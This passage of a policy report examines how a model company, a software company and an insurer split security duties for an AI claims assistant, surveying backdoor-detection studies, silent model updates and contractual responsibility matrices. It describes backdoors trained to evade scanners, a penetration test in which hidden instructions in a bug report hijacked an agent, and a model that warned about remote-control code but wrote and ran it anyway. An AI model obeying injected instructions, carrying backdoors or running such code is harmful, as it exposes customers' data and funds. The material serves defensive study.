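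The reviewer caught 40 of 47 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. It caught none of the 48 backdoored models whose supplier had used adapters, a form of fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the model and takes less computation. Comparing the two models' outputs on six example tasks caught 41 of those 48. The reviewer also missed all 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address. The main experiments used a model with 270 million parameters, far below the tens of billions in NIST's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

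When backdoors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If one in 1,000 fine-tuned models has a backdoor and Bulut's rates apply, scanning 1,000 models would produce about 22 false alarms and, most likely, one correct alarm. The software company may lack the staff to investigate them all.

An attacker who knows the method can also avoid it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared weights in a different way and recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. Khilar then trained new backdoors with a penalty for anything the method would detect. The method failed on these backdoors, which still worked every time.

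*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) is the final report on several years of work on backdoors by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The researchers found that analysing a model's weights to detect a backdoor works best on small models for which the defender has clean examples, and much less well on large ones. Searching for the trigger that activates the backdoor was more successful but needs much more computing. They consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. They also found that nobody can reliably remove a backdoor without damaging the model, so a software company that finds one would do better to discard the model than to try to clean it.

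Some backdoors may be impossible to find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power and access to the weights. Khilar points out that proofs of undetectability assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only add poisoned text to the training data has less control. Scanning is therefore more promising against an outsider who poisoned the data than against a dishonest model company, so the software company needs reasons beyond a clean scan to trust its supplier.

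In most of this research, the defender has something that a software company may lack, such as clean models for comparison. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for testing defenders who have the weights and know what behaviour they are worried about, but have no training data or trusted reference model. A company that downloads open weights from a producer it doesn't know well is in roughly this position.

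For a hosted model, the model company is the only party in the chain that can run these scans. If it tells the insurer that it scanned for backdoors, the insurer needs to know which kinds of backdoor the scan can detect and what size of models the method has been tested on.

### Model updates

Booth and colleagues recommend retesting a model when someone retrains it or adds new data sources. With a hosted model, the model company knows when it has retrained the model, but only the software company has its own instructions and sample claims to test with. The software company may not know that the model has changed.

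Model producers sometimes change a model without announcing it. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable to ChatGPT users. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. A claims assistant built on a model that changed in this way might start accepting claimants' accounts too readily, and the software company would have no new version number to indicate the change.

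Some services offer dated versions of a model, which customers tend to treat as fixed. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request 11,600 times under each of six OpenAI model names. OpenAI returned a code with each reply to identify the configuration that had produced it. Even the steadiest dated version returned 37 different codes, and the most common one accounted for only 18.8% of its replies. A new code can reflect different hardware or software as well as changed weights, so a customer can't use the codes to tell whether it still has the model it tested. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated and doesn't provide it in its newer interface.

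A customer can watch the model's behaviour instead. Before a language model writes each token, which is a word or part of one, it computes a probability for every token it could write. Some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded these values for the first token of each reply. They compared each day's values with the next day's using the formula

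S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two days. The values fluctuate even when nobody changes the model, so the researchers counted a change only when S was high in absolute terms and also far above its usual level for that service.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models run by hosting companies. Customers might expect these models to be the most stable because the published weights stay the same. The researchers found no changes in 19 services from OpenAI and two in four from Azure. Those numbers are too small to show that resold models change more often, but they give a software company a reason to monitor the platform separately from the model's producer. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier changes, two did not reply and two declined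 to give details.

Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although adapters were harder to detect. It works only where the host reports log probabilities, as 23% of the reachable services on a large marketplace did. It also can't distinguish a new model from a change in the host's hardware or software.

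One model appears in both studies, a GPT-4o version dated August 2024. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in it between June and December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 configuration codes for it in the spring of 2026. The periods differ, but it seems likely that many configuration changes have little effect on what the model writes.

A host could also send some requests to a cheaper model and charge for the advertised one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that customers struggle to catch this because a dishonest host could recognise test questions and use the advertised model only for those, or mix replies from both models. *API-TAIL* (2026) introduces a test that needs only the text of the replies. It looks for individual replies that remain unusual for the advertised model, because substitution adds such outliers, whereas an honest host's undocumented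 settings tend to shift all the replies together.

For the claims assistant, the most useful check is probably to run a fixed set of old claims with known correct payments. The software company can do this every night and investigate when the results change. The check covers the behaviour the insurer cares about, whatever caused the change, but it finds a problem only after the new model has gone into use. To test a new model beforehand, the software company needs a notice period in its contract, unless it uses downloaded weights and installs each new version itself.

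### Agents that use tools

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as reading files, sending emails or running code. If the claims assistant could issue payments, an instruction hidden in a letter could cause a loss without a handler reviewing the recommendation first. Control over the tools then matters as much as the model's resistance to prompt injection, and the model company often has no part in controlling them.

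*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two penetration tests that the authors' team at IBM carried out in 2025 on commercial agent products. In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. One product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and proposed fixes. Anyone who could file a bug report could attack it. The testers hid instructions in a report, inside an empty link that people could not see on the page but the assistant could read. When the project's owner asked the assistant to look at the report, it followed the hidden instructions.

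The developers had allowed the assistant to use only certain system commands. Two of these could start other programs, and the testers used them to take control of the machine. From there they could reach stored copies of other customers' code. The developers ran open-source models on their own company's computers, so they had full access to the weights, but that access did not help fix the list of commands or the weak separation between customers. In the claims example, a similar fault could expose the insurer's files through an attack on a different customer of the software company, and the insurer could do little to prevent it.

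The developers argued that owners consented to the assistant's actions when they asked it to look at a report. Eykholt and colleagues reject this, because the owners could not see the instructions they were supposedly approving. The same problem limits the insurer's use of human approval, because a handler who sees only the visible letter may approve an action that hidden text caused. The software company could help by showing handlers the full text that the model received and each action it proposes.

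The other product let customers build their own agents and ran their code on the provider's machines. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control, the model generated a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also run code through a debugging page without involving the model, so better training would not have prevented this. The provider had placed few restrictions on the code because it expected customers to add safeguards before deploying their agents. But customers could not secure the provider's machines, where the testers found security certificates and data left over from earlier sessions.

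Existing monitoring also missed malicious activity, because the agents' actions came from trusted internal services. Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agent code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, and restricting its network connections. They also recommend checking each proposed action against rules and recording what the agent did and why. Most of this has to be done by whoever runs the tools, which is usually the software company but may be the model company or cloud platform if the agent uses tools on their servers.

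Two tests can't show how common these faults are. The testers also had the GitHub assistant's source code, though they believe an outsider could have learned much the same by experiment. In February 2026, they found related problems in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw had more safeguards, including sandboxes and detailed lists of permitted users and tools, but its main session ran outside a sandbox by default, with the same powers as the user who had installed it. The rules were also so complicated that users could easily weaken them by mistake.

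Eykholt and colleagues compare this with the cloud, where providers and customers have defined duties. They argue that developers of AI products often rely on vague instructions to the model for security, or leave it to users who cannot fully assess the risks. They call for ready-made sandboxes that developers can add without becoming security experts. If the claims assistant issued payments, the software company could run the code that reads letters in such a sandbox and keep the payment system outside it. The insurer would set the largest payment the assistant may make alone, and the software company would enforce that limit in code the model cannot change.

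## How do other frameworks draw the lines?

Several frameworks from government agencies, cloud companies and industry groups name the parties that NIST's table leaves out. The frameworks differ on how many parties there are and how much of the work falls to the buyer.

### Government guidelines

In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries in all endorsed. The guidelines divide responsibility between two roles, provider and user, and assign most of it to the provider. Under the guidelines, providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users often can't see enough of a component, or don't know enough about it, to deal with its risks. If a provider can't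 remove a risk, it should tell users which risks they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

Because there are only two roles, a company in the middle of the chain, such as the software company in the claims example, holds both. If the model company warns it that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents, the software company has to reduce that risk or pass the warning on to the insurer. The guidelines don't specify how much the model company must do before a warning is enough.

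The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, divides the work more finely. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy one in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control access to the data and look after its integrity. The code also defines end-users and affected entities, mainly as people whom the other parties should inform and protect. Each of the 13 principles lists the parties it mainly applies to, and many of the detailed provisions name the party that has to act.

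For example, developers must test a model or system before releasing it, and system operators must test it again before deploying it, with the developers' help. The code also recommends that developers help operators prepare for changes to a model, for instance by giving them early access to the new version. That would give the software company time to test it.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and main roles.

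These roles depend on what a company does, so a change in how the software is delivered can move a duty from one company to another. The software company is a developer because it builds the assistant. If it also hosts the assistant, it is probably the system operator, which leaves the insurer as a data custodian whose staff are end-users. If the insurer installs the assistant on its own servers, it becomes a system operator and takes on duties such as logging and monitoring.

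### Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance

Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model adapts the company's model for cloud services. It has three layers: the AI platform, which runs the AI model; the AI application, through which people use it; and AI usage, which covers what those people do with it. With a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft is responsible for the platform and the application. A customer that rents a model through Azure builds its own application and the application's safety systems. A customer that runs its own model on rented machines is responsible for nearly everything above the hardware.

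The model works well for a single purchase, but it has only two parties, Microsoft and its customer. If the software company builds the claims assistant on Azure, it is the customer, and the insurer does not appear. The software company would need to divide duties with the insurer separately when it sells the assistant.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix covers more of the chain, with five roles. A cloud service provider supplies computing, and a model provider supplies the model. An orchestrated service provider runs services that connect models with data and tools, an application provider supplies the finished application, and an AI customer uses it. If the software company bought a ready-made service to search the insurer's files and pass the results to the model, the seller of that service would be the orchestrated service provider.

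Version 1.0 of the matrix, from July 2025, contained 243 control objectives, which are statements of what a safeguard should achieve. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), version 1.1 has 247 and keeps the five roles. Although the change is small, a contract that cites the matrix should give the version.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

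The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS. Its founding members included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. CoSAI's announcement, *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong*, argued that the cloud's split of responsibility between provider and customer does not suit products that combine several vendors, other people's training data and agents that act for users. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, has five layers and eight roles.

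| Layer | What it covers | Roles | In the insurer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Policies on use, staff training, compliance with the rules of the industry | AI system users; AI system governance | Claims handlers and the insurer's risk managers |
| AI Information | Quality, origin, privacy and classification of data | Data provider | The insurer, for its claims files |
| AI Application | The application, its connections to data, and its safeguards | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider | The software company and the maker of any agent toolkit it uses |
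| AI Platform | The service that runs the model, and the computers beneath it | AI model serving; AI platform provider; agentic platform and framework provider | The model company or a cloud platform |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider | The model company |

The main additions to the three-layer models are a top layer for the rules of industries such as insurance and healthcare, and a bottom layer for the supply of models. CoSAI reasons that the layers always depend on one another in the same way, however companies organise themselves. An application needs a platform to run its model, whoever owns them. Requirements pass down from the business layer. If an insurance regulator wants records of every automated decision, for example, the insurer has to get the software company to keep them, and the software company may need data from the model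 company.

CoSAI's central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result. Other parties may be responsible for doing the work or may support it. For access to accounts, for example, the organisation that uses the AI is accountable, the cloud or platform provider is responsible, and the application developer supports it. The insurer therefore answers for a former employee's open account, even though another company's software controls the login.

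The rule is meant to shorten arguments after an incident. When a chatbot leaks personal data, the model provider may blame the settings, the cloud provider may blame its customer, and the application team may blame the model. If each safeguard has an accountable party, investigators can ask which safeguard failed and go to the company accountable for it.

CoSAI follows the rule in its detailed tables. Four of them cover 17 activities, such as "integration security" and "shadow AI detection" (finding AI tools that staff use without approval), and each activity has one accountable party. However, these tables have at most five columns for the parties, so some of the eight roles are missing. Data providers and companies that only serve models have no columns of their own.

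The rule fails in CoSAI's summary matrix, which combines the five layers with four types of service: finished AI applications, AI platforms, platforms for building agents, and rented infrastructure. Each of the 20 combinations has one entry for the customer and one for the provider. CoSAI defines "customer-owned" as full accountability for the customer, with no default controls from the provider, and "provider-managed" as the provider owning and operating the layer. Seven combinations have both of these contradictory labels: all five layers for rented infrastructure, and the business layer for both kinds of platform. In another 11, the customer's entry is "shared" but the provider's is still "provider-managed".

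A software company that runs an open-weight model on rented machines and its infrastructure provider could each use this matrix to argue that the other is responsible for the model's security. The framework's appendix divides responsibility more sensibly. In the platform layer, the customer looks after the operating system, model-serving software, guardrails and monitoring, while the provider looks after computing, storage and networks. The summary matrix probably fails because it gives each layer a single label, which can't show that two companies are accountable for different activities in the same layer.

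CoSAI also departs from the rule in its list of the evidence that each layer should produce, where three of the five layers have two accountable parties. It suggests giving the framework to a language model and asking it to draw up a responsibility matrix for a particular product, with one accountable party for each component. Anyone who tries this should check the result against the detailed tables, because the framework contradicts itself.

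CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for doing it. That suits fine-tuning through the provider's own service. But if the developer downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own machines, the provider may not even know, so holding it accountable doesn't help much. The developer could itself count as a model provider, because CoSAI's definition includes companies that significantly modify a model for distribution, but the parties would have to agree on what "significantly" means.

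### Agents and the shift of accountability

CoSAI moves accountability from the user towards the suppliers as an agent gains autonomy. It uses six levels of autonomy, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. The claims assistant could operate at any of them.

| Level | What people do | The claims assistant at this level | Who is accountable for its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carry out all the work | Answers questions about the policy wording | The insurer |
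| L1 | Start each action | Summarises a letter when a handler asks | The insurer |
| L2 | Approve plans | Proposes a payment and issues it after a handler approves | The software company |
| L3 | Monitor actively | Issues small payments while a handler watches | The software company |
| L4 | Deal with exceptions | Settles ordinary claims and refers unusual ones | The software company and the provider of the agent platform |
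| L5 | Review afterwards | Settles claims and changes customers' policies | The software company and the provider of the agent platform |

The argument for this shift is that a handler who starts every action can see what the assistant is doing, whereas an insurer whose assistant works alone depends on safeguards that others built. At L2, the software company must build the approval process, and at L3 it must enforce the limits on what the assistant may do. At the highest levels, the insurer remains accountable for setting those limits, deciding when staff should step in, and making sure they can. CoSAI also wants people to be able to intervene immediately with every autonomous agent. Its example has five grades of intervention, from an automatic correction to an emergency shutdown, with a target of ten seconds for halting an agent after a safety violation.

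The shift creates an awkward incentive, because the insurer may be the one choosing the level. If it moves the assistant from L1 to L4 to save on staff, it gains most of the savings, while its suppliers become accountable for more of what the assistant does. A software company in that position would want a veto over the change or a higher price. At L4 and L5, two suppliers also share accountability for the agent's behaviour, which CoSAI's rule was supposed to prevent. CoSAI advises organisations that use L5 agents to get contractual promises from the agent platform's provider.

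In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance added an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything an agent does and can't delegate that accountability. The Alliance thought this necessary because its matrix was designed for general AI services, not for agents that hand tasks to other agents, keep memories and use other organisations' tools. If the insurer owns the claims agent, it remains accountable at every level of autonomy, and its suppliers answer to it for their own controls. This removes the incentive to hand over control to escape accountability. However, it may be hard on an insurer that can't inspect the agent, which would have a greater need for its suppliers' promises.

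### One duty under every scheme

Prompt injection is a good test of these schemes because all the parties can help defend against it, but none can guarantee protection. The table uses the example of a claimant's letter that contains a hidden instruction to pay the claim in full.

| Scheme | Who has the duty | In the insurer case |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI profile | Each organisation decides which tasks apply to it | An agreement has to name the party |
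| US and UK guidelines of 2023 | The provider of each component, which warns users about what it can't prevent | The model company protects and warns the software company, which does the same for the insurer |
| UK code of practice and ETSI standard | Developers and system operators, who both have to make systems withstand attacks | The model company and the software company, plus the insurer if it runs the assistant |
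| Microsoft's model | Whoever runs the platform, for its filters, and whoever builds the application, for its safety systems | Microsoft and the software company, if the assistant uses a model on Azure |
| AI Controls Matrix | Several roles, because many controls bear on the manipulation of models | Potentially all the parties, control by control |
| CoSAI's example of a data leak | Four parties, each for its own safeguards | The model company, any cloud platform, the software company and the insurer |
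| CoSAI's table of prompts | The party that answers for each type of text sent to the model | The software company or the insurer, depending on how the letter arrives |

The schemes differ most on the insurer's responsibilities. Under the 2023 guidelines, it mainly receives protection and warnings. In CoSAI's example of an attacker using a chatbot to extract personal data, the organisation that deploys the chatbot must classify its data, decide what the chatbot may read and plan for incidents. CoSAI's position seems more realistic, because only the insurer knows which of its files are sensitive. But a supplier could also use that position to blame its customer for allowing too much access.

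The frameworks also differ on whether they make a party responsible for an outcome or for specific safeguards. The UK code requires developers and system operators to ensure that systems withstand hostile inputs, which nobody can fully guarantee. CoSAI mostly assigns tasks that a company can complete and demonstrate. For example, the application developer checks inputs and restricts access to data, and the cloud provider isolates customers from one another. The exception is the model provider, which is accountable not only for documenting its model's known weaknesses but also for the model's "susceptibility to prompt injection", which it can reduce but not eliminate.

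CoSAI's two answers are hard to reconcile. Its table of prompts assigns responsibility for text by type. For a finished application such as the claims assistant, the customer is accountable for whatever its users enter, and the application developer is accountable for documents that the application retrieves. The insurer is therefore accountable for the claimant's letter if a handler uploads it, but the software company is accountable if the assistant retrieves the same letter from the claims file, even though the hidden instruction is equally dangerous either way. Where a customer builds on a platform, the table makes retrieved documents a shared duty, which again leaves no single accountable party.

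Anyone applying CoSAI's tables to three parties has to work through them twice, once for each sale, because the software company is the customer in the first sale and the application developer in the second. They should also check that the software company hasn't promised the insurer something it expected the platform to provide.

### What experts think

All these schemes reflect the judgement of the bodies that wrote them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted a much wider group for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries, working in universities, companies, governments and civil society, who should deal with AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts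 completed all three.

The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for 24 risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Responsibility combined whether an actor should lead on a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 103 of them claimed expertise in attacks on AI systems and their security vulnerabilities. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and most experts chose the median itself.

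General-purpose AI developers, the closest match to NIST's AI model producers, had median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public and others affected by AI scored 2 or 3 on responsibility for most risks, but they and AI users scored 4 or 5 on vulnerability for nearly all. The experts also considered finance and insurance highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems.

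The experts estimated at least a 5% chance that each of the 24 risks, including attacks on AI systems, would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. They gave a higher figure, 12%, for the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, which is a separate risk from attacks on AI systems. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other experts and less accurate than trained forecasters. About 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America.

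One expert objected to what they described as the consensus view, that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. They thought that the vulnerability lies in the system, that no system can secure itself, and that the company that deploys a model should protect it. Another expert argued that only external safeguards can reduce prompt injection, and that even these will sometimes fail.

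The objection is persuasive for prompt injection, where code outside the model can enforce limits that the model can't. It is weaker for poisoned training data, which a company that deploys a hosted model can't inspect. The study put attacks on models, software tools and hardware in a single category, so developers have one score for both cases. The researchers also didn't ask separately who can act and who should, although they think disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values and that more data won't resolve them.

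According to Saeri and colleagues, spreading responsibility across several actors can provide several layers of defence, but it may also result in no one taking responsibility for a shared duty. Under CoSAI's rule, the parties can keep these layers and still make someone responsible for each one, as long as they apply the rule to individual safeguards. The software company can be responsible for the payment limit in the code and the insurer for the handler's review, and neither can use the other's safeguard as an excuse for neglecting its own.

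The study is less useful for dividing work between those two companies. It defines an AI deployer as an organisation that puts AI systems into products or services, whether for its own use or for customers. Both companies fit that definition, the software company when it sells the assistant and the insurer when it uses the assistant to settle claims. A high score for deployers would therefore support giving more of the work to either one. The software company could also count as a developer of specialised AI.

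## How can an agreement assign each practice?

An agreement can divide the work in a responsibility matrix, a table that shows which party does each task and what evidence it owes the others. In the claims example, the insurer and the software company would draw up the matrix together and attach it to their contract. Suppose the software company hosts the assistant and uses a hosted model without fine-tuning it, and a claims handler approves every payment.

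### Building the matrix

The parties should write those facts into the agreement, because the division depends on them. If the software company later switched to an open-weight model, it would have its own copy of the weights to protect, and the matrix would need new entries.

The parties can then mark each of the AI profile's 48 tasks as included or omitted, with a reason for each omission. They also need to add duties that the profile doesn't cover, such as closing a claims handler's account when they leave.

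Each included task needs one responsible party, in line with CoSAI's rule, so the parties have to split any task that needs two companies.

The parties also have to agree what counts as finishing a task. "Test the assistant" could mean trying it on five letters in an afternoon or having outside specialists test it for a month. Under task PO.4.1, an organisation defines criteria for its security checks and tracks them throughout development. A criterion works well in a contract if someone who took no part in the work can tell whether the responsible party has met it.

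Under PO.3.3, an organisation sets up its tools to produce artefacts, which Booth and colleagues define as pieces of evidence, giving the example of an attestation of a training dataset's integrity and provenance. Automatically produced records cost less than reports written for a single customer, so a supplier is more likely to agree to provide them often.

An agreement should require evidence more often for things that change quickly. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, contrasts fine-tuning, which a company may do only once, with the documents a system retrieves while running, which may change all the time. A yearly report may be enough for the locks on a data centre, but not for a model that changes every month.

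The matrix below is only an illustration. NIST does not assign these tasks to parties, and the deadlines and test sizes are invented. The last column records who must tell whom when something changes.

| Task | Responsible party | The task is done when | Evidence and when it is due | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PO.1.3: give suppliers security requirements | Software company | Its contract with the model company contains all the model company's duties in this matrix | A list matching each duty to a clause, before the insurer signs and at each renewal | Software company tells the insurer if the model company refuses or changes a term |
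| PS.1.3: protect weights | Model company | Only approved staff can use the weights, through tools that record each access | Summary of an outside audit, every year | Model company tells the software company within 72 hours of discovering a theft or alteration |
| PS.2.1: let acquirers verify releases | Software company | The insurer can check a digital signature on every release of the plug-in | The signature, with each release | Software company tells the insurer before changing its signing key |
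| PW.3.1: check training data | Model company | It has run its listed checks and recorded the sources it could not verify | Signed statement of checks and gaps, with each new model | Model company tells the software company if it later finds poisoned data |
| PW.4.4: verify acquired components | Software company | The model reaches agreed scores on 500 old claims and 100 hostile letters | Test results, before launch and before each change of model | Software company tells the insurer if a score falls below the agreed level |
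| PW.5.1: code securely | Software company | The code checks every file, encodes every reply and blocks payments above the insurer's limits | Results of code review and tests, with each major release | Insurer tells the software company when its limits change |
| PW.8.2: test the software | Software company | Outside testers have attacked the assistant for ten days, and no serious fault remains without the insurer's written consent | Testers' report, every year and before each major release | Software company tells the insurer about a serious fault within two days |
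| RV.1.1: gather and investigate reports | Software company | A named team reviews alerts every working day and answers credible reports within five days | Numbers of alerts, reports and open cases, every month | Software company tells the insurer and the model company when an attack gets past its checks |
| RV.1.3: have a disclosure policy | Software company | It has published an address for reports and deadlines for answering and fixing them | The policy, every year | Software company tells the insurer and the model company when the address or a deadline changes |
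| RV.2.2: plan responses to vulnerabilities | Insurer | It has written rules for switching off the assistant, and its staff have settled claims by hand for a day | Record of the exercise, twice a year | Insurer tells the software company when it switches the assistant off or on |

The software company has seven of the ten tasks because it writes the code and deals with both of the other parties. It may not do most of the work, though, because protecting the weights may occupy a whole department at the model company. The model company also needs its own disclosure policy, which would go in a separate row.

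The matrix will go out of date. Task PO.2.1 includes a periodic review of roles and responsibilities, so the parties could schedule one each year and hold another whenever one of the facts behind the division changes.

### Entries that are hard to settle

**Training data (PW.3.1).** Neither the insurer nor the software company can check the data, and the model company can't guarantee that none of it is poisoned. The matrix therefore requires the model company to provide a list of checks and gaps. The model company may still object if the list reveals its sources. It might be more willing to name only its methods, such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, which are examples from Booth and colleagues. The insurer would then know what kinds of check the model company made but not how much of the data they covered, so it could set a lower payment limit until it has more experience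 with the assistant.

**Testing (PW.8.2).** Each party tests a different combination of components, so the full matrix needs two more rows, one for the model company's tests of the model and one for the insurer's tests with its own claims and staff accounts. The parties are likely to disagree most about the pass mark. If the contract requires that no prompt injection succeed, the software company will either fail or choose a weak test.

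Limits in the code are better treated separately from the model's recommendations. A hidden instruction should never produce a payment above the limit, so a single such payment is a fault. For recommendations, the testers can report what share of hostile letters worked, and the insurer can decide whether its handlers are likely to catch the bad recommendations that result. The contract should also fix the number of attempts, because more attempts usually mean more successes. The software company also needs the model company's permission, since an attack on the assistant sends hostile text to the model company's service. Booth and colleagues suggest automating tests so that developers can repeat them after later changes. The software company could add every successful attack to its regular tests.

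**Monitoring (RV.1.1).** The software company has this task because it knows what a suspicious payment looks like. The model company may notice the same hidden sentence in text from many customers, so the agreement could also require it to warn the software company about such attacks. The parties also need to agree on who keeps the full letters and for how long.

Daily review can be expensive. If the insurer receives 2,000 letters a day and the software company's filter flags 2% of them, the software company's team has 40 to read. At ten minutes each, that takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, or most of one person's working day. The software company may want to charge for this or raise the filter's threshold. The contract should prohibit it from raising the threshold without telling the insurer.

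**Stopping the assistant (RV.2.2).** The insurer is responsible for this decision because only it knows whether its staff can cope without the assistant. But the software company may discover a serious fault at night, when nobody at the insurer is available to decide. The agreement could let either the insurer or the software company stop the assistant, but let only the insurer restart it, after a report from the software company. For example, a rule could be to stop the assistant if handlers miss two hidden instructions in one week. If the plan includes returning to an earlier version of the hosted model, the software company needs the model company's promise to keep that version available.

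### The missing contract

The matrix assigns two tasks to the model company, but the company has to do them only if it has accepted them in its own contract. The insurer usually has no contract with the model company.

The gap can be wider when a company uses a model through a cloud platform. Schnurr points out that the company has a contract with the platform but may have none with the model's producer. Three contracts would then separate the insurer from the producer. An AI agent can extend the chain further by using a search engine or another outside service while it runs. The operator of that service may not know that the service has become part of the product, and Schnurr considers a written agreement with the operator particularly hard to obtain.

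CoSAI warns that separate contracts for models, platforms and agent software leave blind spots, and that handovers fail when nobody oversees the whole system. The insurer can deal with the missing contract in four main ways.

A **flow-down clause** requires a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. For example, the insurer could require the software company to get the model company to promise to protect the weights. This keeps the existing contracts and gives the software company a reason to negotiate with the model company. The insurer can normally enforce the clause only against the software company, though some legal systems let a contract give enforcement rights to someone who did not sign it.

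A flow-down clause has to pass on only the duties that the model company can carry out. If it copies the insurer's whole contract, it will require the model company to do things it can't, such as checking payment limits. A large model company may also refuse to change its standard terms for a small customer. Schnurr argues that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk uses if duties to share information seem uncertain or excessive. His paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to, and Microsoft is such a supplier. The argument is still plausible, particularly if every customer asks for different evidence.

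Deadlines add up along the chain. In the matrix, the model company has 72 hours to report a theft of weights to the software company. If the software company then has 24 hours to tell the insurer, the insurer may not hear for 96 hours. A cloud platform with its own 24-hour deadline would increase this to 120. If the insurer needs to know within 72 hours, the parties have to give each company a shorter deadline so that the total is no more than 72.

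If all three companies sign one agreement, the model company owes its duties directly to the insurer and can warn it without going through the software company. But a model company that serves 200 software companies, each with 50 customers, would face up to 10,000 such agreements. It is more likely to sign one with a very large insurer or one that already buys from it directly. The insurer could instead open its own account with the model company and let the assistant use it. The insurer would then have a direct contract, though probably on standard terms, and would have to protect the account's access keys.

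**Published commitments.** The insurer can also rely on what the model company tells all its customers. CoSAI expects model providers to publish and maintain information about versions and vulnerabilities. Relying on published commitments requires no negotiation, but the model company may be free to change its policies, and the insurer may have no claim if the model company ignores them. The insurer and the software company can reduce the risk by attaching dated copies of the policies to their contract. The software company would then watch for changes and report them, and an important change would trigger a review of the matrix.

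The software company can choose a different model whose producer accepts more of the duties. It could also download an open-weight model and keep its copy if the producer stops offering the model. But it would take on more of the work, and it would know no more about the training data unless the producer had published details. Switching also means repeating the tests, and the other model may be worse at assessing claims. A software company that has already tested an alternative can negotiate with its current supplier from a stronger position.

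The insurer will probably need to combine these. Flow-down clauses suit the few duties that matter most, such as reporting incidents and announcing model changes, and published commitments may be enough for the rest. If the model company will not even promise to report a theft of its weights, the insurer should ask the software company to find another model.

### Supporting clauses

The matrix needs clauses that explain how the parties will handle changes, incidents and disagreements.

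The agreement should define a model change broadly enough to include new weights, filters, hidden instructions and hosting arrangements. It should also set a notice period long enough for testing and fixes. If the software company takes two weeks to test a new model and adjust its instructions, and the insurer takes another week for its own tests, three weeks' notice leaves no time to fix anything. Four weeks' notice would leave one week for fixes, provided the old version stays available throughout. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because waiting four weeks could leave a known weakness open. The model company could make these fixes immediately and announce them the same day.

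**Incidents.** A notice clause has to establish what counts as an incident, when the deadline starts and whom to contact. If it covers only confirmed incidents, a supplier can delay notice by continuing to investigate. If it covers every suspicion, the insurer may receive so many warnings that it overlooks an important one. One solution is for the supplier to send a short warning when it has good reason to suspect that someone has accessed the insurer's data, and a full report later. CoSAI says that incident response stalls if nobody has assigned detection, containment and repair in advance, so the agreement should name a company for each.

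**Vulnerability reports.** A claims handler who finds a letter that fools the assistant can send it to the software company, which can receive all such reports, remove claimants' personal details and forward any that concern the model to the model company. The agreement should allow the insurer's staff to test suspicious letters without breaking the terms of use, and should set how long everyone keeps a fault secret. The deadline for repair should be longer when the model company has to retrain the model. Until the fault is repaired, the software company could block the type of document involved or send every affected claim to a handler.

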